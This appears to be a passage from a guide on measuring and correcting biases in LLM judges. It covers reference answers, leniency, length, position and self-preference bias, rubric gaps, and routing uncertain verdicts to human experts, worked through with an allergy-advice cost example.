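Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this with 160 questions and reference answers written by financial professionals. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease that starts on 1 April affects the accounts to 31 December. The customer pays $3,000 when the lease starts and $9,000 at the end of each year. The correct method spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, so nine months cost $7,875. A judge that counted only the $3,000 paid so far would mark the correct answer as wrong.

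The team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and experts marked 1,200 answers from six models. Five of those models then acted as judges. The table shows GPT-4o's kappa with the experts when it chose between a right answer and a wrong one.

| Reference shown to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
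| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The questions GPT-4o got wrong are probably harder for any judge, but difficulty can't be the main problem, because giving the judge an expert's answer restored most of its agreement with the experts. The same comparison can help find the cause of other disagreements. If the judge agrees with the experts once it has a correct reference answer, it couldn't answer the question itself; otherwise, the cause is probably something else.

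A model can write the reference answer, but someone has to check it. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' kappa was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's checked answer and 0.46 with no reference. With a reference that people had deliberately made wrong, it fell to 0.21. Unchecked references are risky, since 15 of the 40 that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench were wrong or badly reasoned.

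A newer judge also depended heavily on references. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 score writing that 36 people with writing backgrounds had also rated. On pieces written from a brief, its preferences matched theirs 92% of the time with a reference text and 56% without one, compared with about 50% for guessing. An essay has no single right answer, so the reference probably helped by showing the judge what standard to apply. The effect may be smaller elsewhere, because the team had derived the briefs from the reference texts.

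A judge that is given a reference answer can be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which uses legal questions with official answers, the judge accepted only 3% of the answers people rejected but rejected 15% of those they accepted. Some of the answers that only the judge rejected were consistent with the facts but less specific than it required.

### The judge accepts too much

In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues at the National University of Singapore studied leniency in LLM judges. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. The judges typically accepted over 96% of valid comments but rejected under 25% of invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of valid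 ones.

Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that accepted every comment would reach about 92.5% agreement. High overall agreement therefore hid the problem, as in the allergy example.

The prompt may have made the judges more lenient. It described the feedback and the corrected program as a teaching assistant's work, although a model had written both. Running the judges again without that description would show how much it mattered.

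A team can test a judge for leniency by planting known errors. It takes answers that both the experts and the judge accepted, changes one fact in each (for example, from "whey is a milk protein" to "whey contains no milk") and counts how many the judge now rejects. With 50 planted errors and a rejection rate of 25%, the margin of error is 12 percentage points. Jain and colleagues used real errors, which is more realistic but labour-intensive, as labelling the comments from five of the models took about 200 hours.

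The first remedy was a minority veto, which counted a comment as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges objected. This caught 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of valid ones. Even a veto by a single judge would miss the 26% of invalid comments that no judge objected to. It could also reject up to 42% of valid comments, because the judges unanimously accepted only 58% of them.

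The remedies worked much better for estimating how often a model's feedback was valid. A majority vote was off by up to 14.8 percentage points, or up to 4.8 after the team repaired missing and badly formatted verdicts. The veto was off by at most 2.8 points. The team also extended the correction for a judge's error rates to all 14 judges at once. With expert labels for five models, the corrected estimate for the sixth was off by at most 1.2 points, but without any labels the error reached 15.8 points.

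This correction assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version that lets those rates vary across the test set. Both methods correct the average but leave individual verdicts unchanged, so neither protects the parent who receives one of the bad answers.

### The judge rewards length, structure or confidence

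A judge may have the right fact about whey and still pick the wrong answer because that answer is longer, tidier or more confidently worded. Testing for this requires comparing versions of an answer that say the same thing but differ in these ways, because among ordinary answers, the longer ones often do contain more useful information.

A team can test whether a judge favors longer answers by taking 50 short answers and having someone pad each one without adding a claim. An expert confirms that the meaning hasn't changed, and the judge compares each pair in both orders. If it picks the padded version in 35 pairs, the rate is 70% with a margin of error of 13 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same test works for headings or for phrases such as "it is well established that".

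A slight preference between equally good answers may do no harm if correctness still outweighs it. To measure how much harm the bias does, the team should also pad only the wrong answer in pairs that the judge originally got right, and count how many verdicts change.

Li and colleagues suggest controlling response length and repeating the judgement. Better prompts can also help. One raised GPT-4's accuracy on LLMBar's misleading pairs by about ten points. Splitting each answer into separate claims before judging it removes most of the presentation, but it also hides real faults in presentation, such as an urgent warning buried in the fourth paragraph.

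### The judge favours a position

A team can detect position bias by swapping the order of the two answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with judges from four families of open models released in 2024. The winner changed in 55.4% of pairs overall and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge.

Random inconsistency can't explain rates above 50%. If a judge picks a particular answer with probability *p* whatever the order, the chance that its two verdicts differ is

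2*p*(1 − *p*)

which is highest, at 50%, when *p* is one half. A higher rate means that the position itself is affecting the verdict.

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. This doubles the number of judge calls. It cancels out verdicts that depend only on position, but it also discards any real preference in the reversed pairs, which here were more than half. The remaining verdicts are more trustworthy, as GPT-4o-mini's results on JudgeBench suggested. If most verdicts reverse, the team needs to either replace the judge or have it score one answer at a time.

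### The judge favours its own answers

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) calls this legitimate self-preference if the judge's answer is also better according to trusted labels, and illegitimate if the other answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with trusted scores for the same answers.

According to Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, even this can make incompetence look like bias. A judge that got a question wrong will often fail to recognise the right answer, whether the wrong answer beside it is its own or another model's. Their test has the judge compare its own wrong answer with a better one, then repeats the comparison with another model's wrong answer in place of the judge's. They count only the difference between the two results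 as self-preference.

On a reading comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers an average of 30% of its vote, which looks like bias. But it gave other models' wrong answers 6.5 points more. When the team applied the test to four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance. (The paper also gives a figure of 89.6%, but its abstract and introduction define it differently, so it is safer to ignore.)

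But some of the bias was real. These results cover judges of different sizes from one model family on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests.

| Judge | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The larger judges chose their own worse answers less often, but self-preference accounted for a larger share of the remaining errors. If that pattern holds for today's much stronger models, the problem may be growing. But the evidence comes from a single model family, and other language models supplied the labels. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, but no one can say how much of that preference is bias without applying the same control.

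A judge can also favour answers from other models in its own family. Awuni's judges graded answers from their own family and the other three, but never their own output. The team measured this bias by comparing the support each family's answers received from different judges. A more obvious measure, how much more support a judge gives its own family than the others, makes the strongest family look the most biased. The last column gives this measure, calculated from the published support figures.

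| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift from its own judge | Obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

Yi's judge was as biased as Qwen's, but the obvious measure would have missed this. The average lift of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval top ten, so it could easily change a ranking. Familiar wording is a likely cause. Text from the judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per word, and controlling for this predictability reduced the effect by 61%.

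To remedy self-preference, a team should use a judge from a different family than any of the tested models and hide who wrote each answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated choices of story constraints, which carry no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden. Scores rose when the choices were labeled as the judge's own and fell when they were labeled as another's, whether or not the label was true. A team still needs a judge from a different family when names are hidden, because a judge can
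 see familiar wording. Giving the judge a correct reference answer also helps. In *No Free Labels*, an expert's answer narrowed the gap between how leniently judges treated their own answers and everyone else's.

### The rubric leaves out what experts care about

Sometimes the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric itself is flawed. To check for this, an expert can grade the disputed answers twice, first without the rubric and later by following it exactly. If she agrees with the judge only when she follows the rubric, the rubric is missing something. Her reasons for the first set of grades show what to add, such as "warns that casein on a label also means milk" for a question about milk allergy.

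Instructions and criteria can make a large difference. In the TASTE test of research proposals, Fable 5 beat guessing only when it had the researchers' instructions. In *RAVEL*, removing the rubric reduced agreement by 10 to 20 points, depending on the task. Neither test compared rubrics written by experts with rubrics written by lay people, so the case for having experts write the rubric is indirect. The best support comes from the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, where changing the criteria flipped more verdicts than repeating the grading did.

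Adding a criterion doesn't guarantee that the judge will apply it. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) used a judge to find communication skills in job adverts. Under the prompt's rules, a single mention of mentoring counted only if the advert elaborated on it or gave other evidence, but the judge applied this rule inconsistently. A team should therefore rerun the judge on the disputed answers after each change to the rubric.

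### Personas, larger judges, panels and training

Telling the judge to act as an expert is easy but has little effect. In dietetics and mental health, it brought GPT-4 closer to the experts on only one question in 25.

A larger judge is most useful when the smaller one can't answer the questions itself. If reference answers are available, a mid-sized judge may be enough. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), the open model Qwen3-32B matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 items. A judge stronger than the newest models may not exist. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of correcting its bias can more than halve the number of trusted labels needed.

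Panels of judges help only if the members make different mistakes and are right more often than wrong. If three judges each miss 30% of bad answers, independently of each other, a majority vote misses only 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%. But if each misses 75%, as the Singapore judges did, the majority misses 84%. A minority veto worked better there because majority voting makes lenient judges more lenient. Real judges also share many of their errors, so the gain in the first example would usually be smaller.

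Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of a judge panel changed 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel that represented every model family equally. *DAFE* (2025) reduces the number of judge calls by using a third judge only when the first two disagree. For pass/fail verdicts, this gives the same result as always asking all three, because a third vote can't overturn two that match.

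Training or tuning a judge on expert labels can bring it closer to those experts, but *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that trained judges inherit the biases and inconsistencies of the people who labelled the data. Tuning can also fit the sample too closely. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers repeatedly adjusted a prompt until DeepSeek's verdicts came closer to 540 human labels. On 108 new items, DeepSeek's weighted kappa fell from 0.555 to 0.350, while Kimi, using the same prompt, stayed at 0.71. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with people but cost too much to use on the full dataset. Any team that tunes a judge needs to test it on a second set of labels not used in the tuning.

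### Sending uncertain answers to experts

No remedy removes every error, so a team may let the judge decide the easy cases and send the rest to experts. This requires a usable measure of the judge's confidence. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found that GPT-4's own probabilities were too high. On AlpacaEval, its confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points.

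Their alternative, "simulated annotators", runs the judge five times on each item. Each run's prompt includes five examples of a different person's past preferences, for the judge to imitate. The confidence score is the average probability of the winning verdict, which is low when the runs disagree. This reduced the average error to 9.5 points. Most of the gain may come from varying the prompt rather than imitating people, because examples with random labels reduced the error to 11.3.

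The next step is to set a confidence threshold using a sample of human labels. The team starts with a very high threshold and looks only at the verdicts above it. It counts the disagreements with people and calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, allowing for chance. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the upper limit exceeds the rate it is willing to tolerate. In symbols, the guarantee is

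P(judge agrees with people, given confidence ≥ *λ*) ≥ 1 − *α*

where *λ* is the threshold and *α* is the tolerated disagreement. The guarantee itself holds with a chosen probability, 90% in the paper, because the labelled sample might be unlucky.

On Chatbot Arena votes, with a target of 85% agreement, the method met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials and gave verdicts on 63% of the pairs. It tried two cheap judges first and used GPT-4 for only 17.5% of the verdicts. Trusting every GPT-4 verdict with at least 85% confidence met the target in one trial in 1,000. In a separate check with a 90% target, the undecided pairs were also harder for people. They agreed with the majority 82% of the time on these pairs and 90% on the rest. An item the judge can't settle may therefore need two experts.

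The guarantee assumes that future answers resemble the labelled sample and that the labels are right. Jung and colleagues tested the first assumption by setting the threshold on some models' answers and applying it to others'. The target was still met in over 90% of trials, but all the answers came from the same dataset. The labels were people's preferences, so a team that needs expert agreement has to set the threshold with expert labels.

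### A worked example with costs

Suppose an allergy charity's assistant gives 10,000 answers a month. The judge costs 2 cents per answer, a dietitian's review costs $10, and the charity will tolerate 10% disagreement. Dietitians first label 500 answers, which costs $5,000.

| Confidence threshold | Answers above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 6 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
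| 0.90 | 300 | 15 | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| 0.80 | 350 | 25 | 7.1% | 9.2% |
| 0.70 | 400 | 36 | 9.0% | 11.1% |

The charity should choose 0.80. At 0.70 the observed rate is still below 10%, but the upper limit isn't. At 0.80 the judge decides 70% of answers and dietitians review the other 3,000 each month. That costs $30,200 ($200 for the judge and $30,000 for the dietitians), compared with $100,000 for dietitians to review everything.

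Almost all the money goes on dietitians, so a better judge can easily save more than it costs. Spending an extra 20 cents on every answer would cost $2,000 a month, which the charity would recover if the better judge spared the dietitians 200 reviews. The charity would save more by running the expensive judge only on the 3,000 uncertain answers and giving it its own threshold.

The judge would still get about 500 of its 7,000 verdicts wrong each month, and the guarantee does not distinguish needless rejections from dangerous acceptances. For allergy advice, the charity should apply the method to acceptances alone, with a much stricter limit. To show with 90% confidence that dietitians would reject at most 1% of these acceptances, it would need at least 230 labelled acceptances with no mistakes.

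### Confident mistakes and random checks

A judge that is confidently wrong about everything would fail at every threshold, so all the answers would go to the dietitians and the charity would lose only the savings from using the judge. Confident mistakes on one topic are more dangerous. Suppose the judge always treats whey as safe, with 99% confidence, and this produces a wrong verdict on 1% of the assistant's answers. The labelled sample would contain about five such cases, which could easily be among the 25 disagreements at the chosen threshold. The guarantee would still hold, but every month the judge would pass 100 dangerous answers that no dietitian saw.

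Adding more judges may not help, since a quarter of the invalid comments in Singapore were missed by all 14 judges. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), pairs of leading models disagreed on 10% to 22% of conversations, mostly ambiguous ones. Disagreement between judges is therefore a good way to find borderline cases but a poor way to find errors they share. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* recommends that people concentrate on cases the judge flags as borderline or inconsistent, but reviewing only those cases would never uncover the whey problem. Checking only disputed items can also distort a judge's measured performance, as He and colleagues found.

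Dietitians therefore also need to check a random sample of the answers the judge decided confidently. Checking 200 of the 7,000 each month costs $2,000 and has about a 94% chance of including at least one of the 100 whey errors. One case may look like a stray mistake, so the dietitian should record the reason and the charity should test the judge on other whey questions. The sample also helps check whether the overall limit still holds. A sample of 200 would contain 28 or more disagreements only about 4% of the time if the true disagreement rate were 10%, so a count that high is a good reason to stop and reset the threshold.

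The dietitians should give their own verdict before they see the judge's. University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who correct a judge's output can start rubber-stamping it, and the check would then miss the errors it is meant to find.

The charity needs a new threshold whenever it changes the judge model or the judge's prompt, because both the verdicts and the confidence scores may change. It can run the new judge on answers the dietitians have already labelled, which takes little extra work, though it should keep some labels back if it tries several prompts. A new version of the assistant takes more work to check. It may make different mistakes or word them more persuasively, so the dietitians have to label a fresh sample of its answers before the judge can again decide any of them alone.
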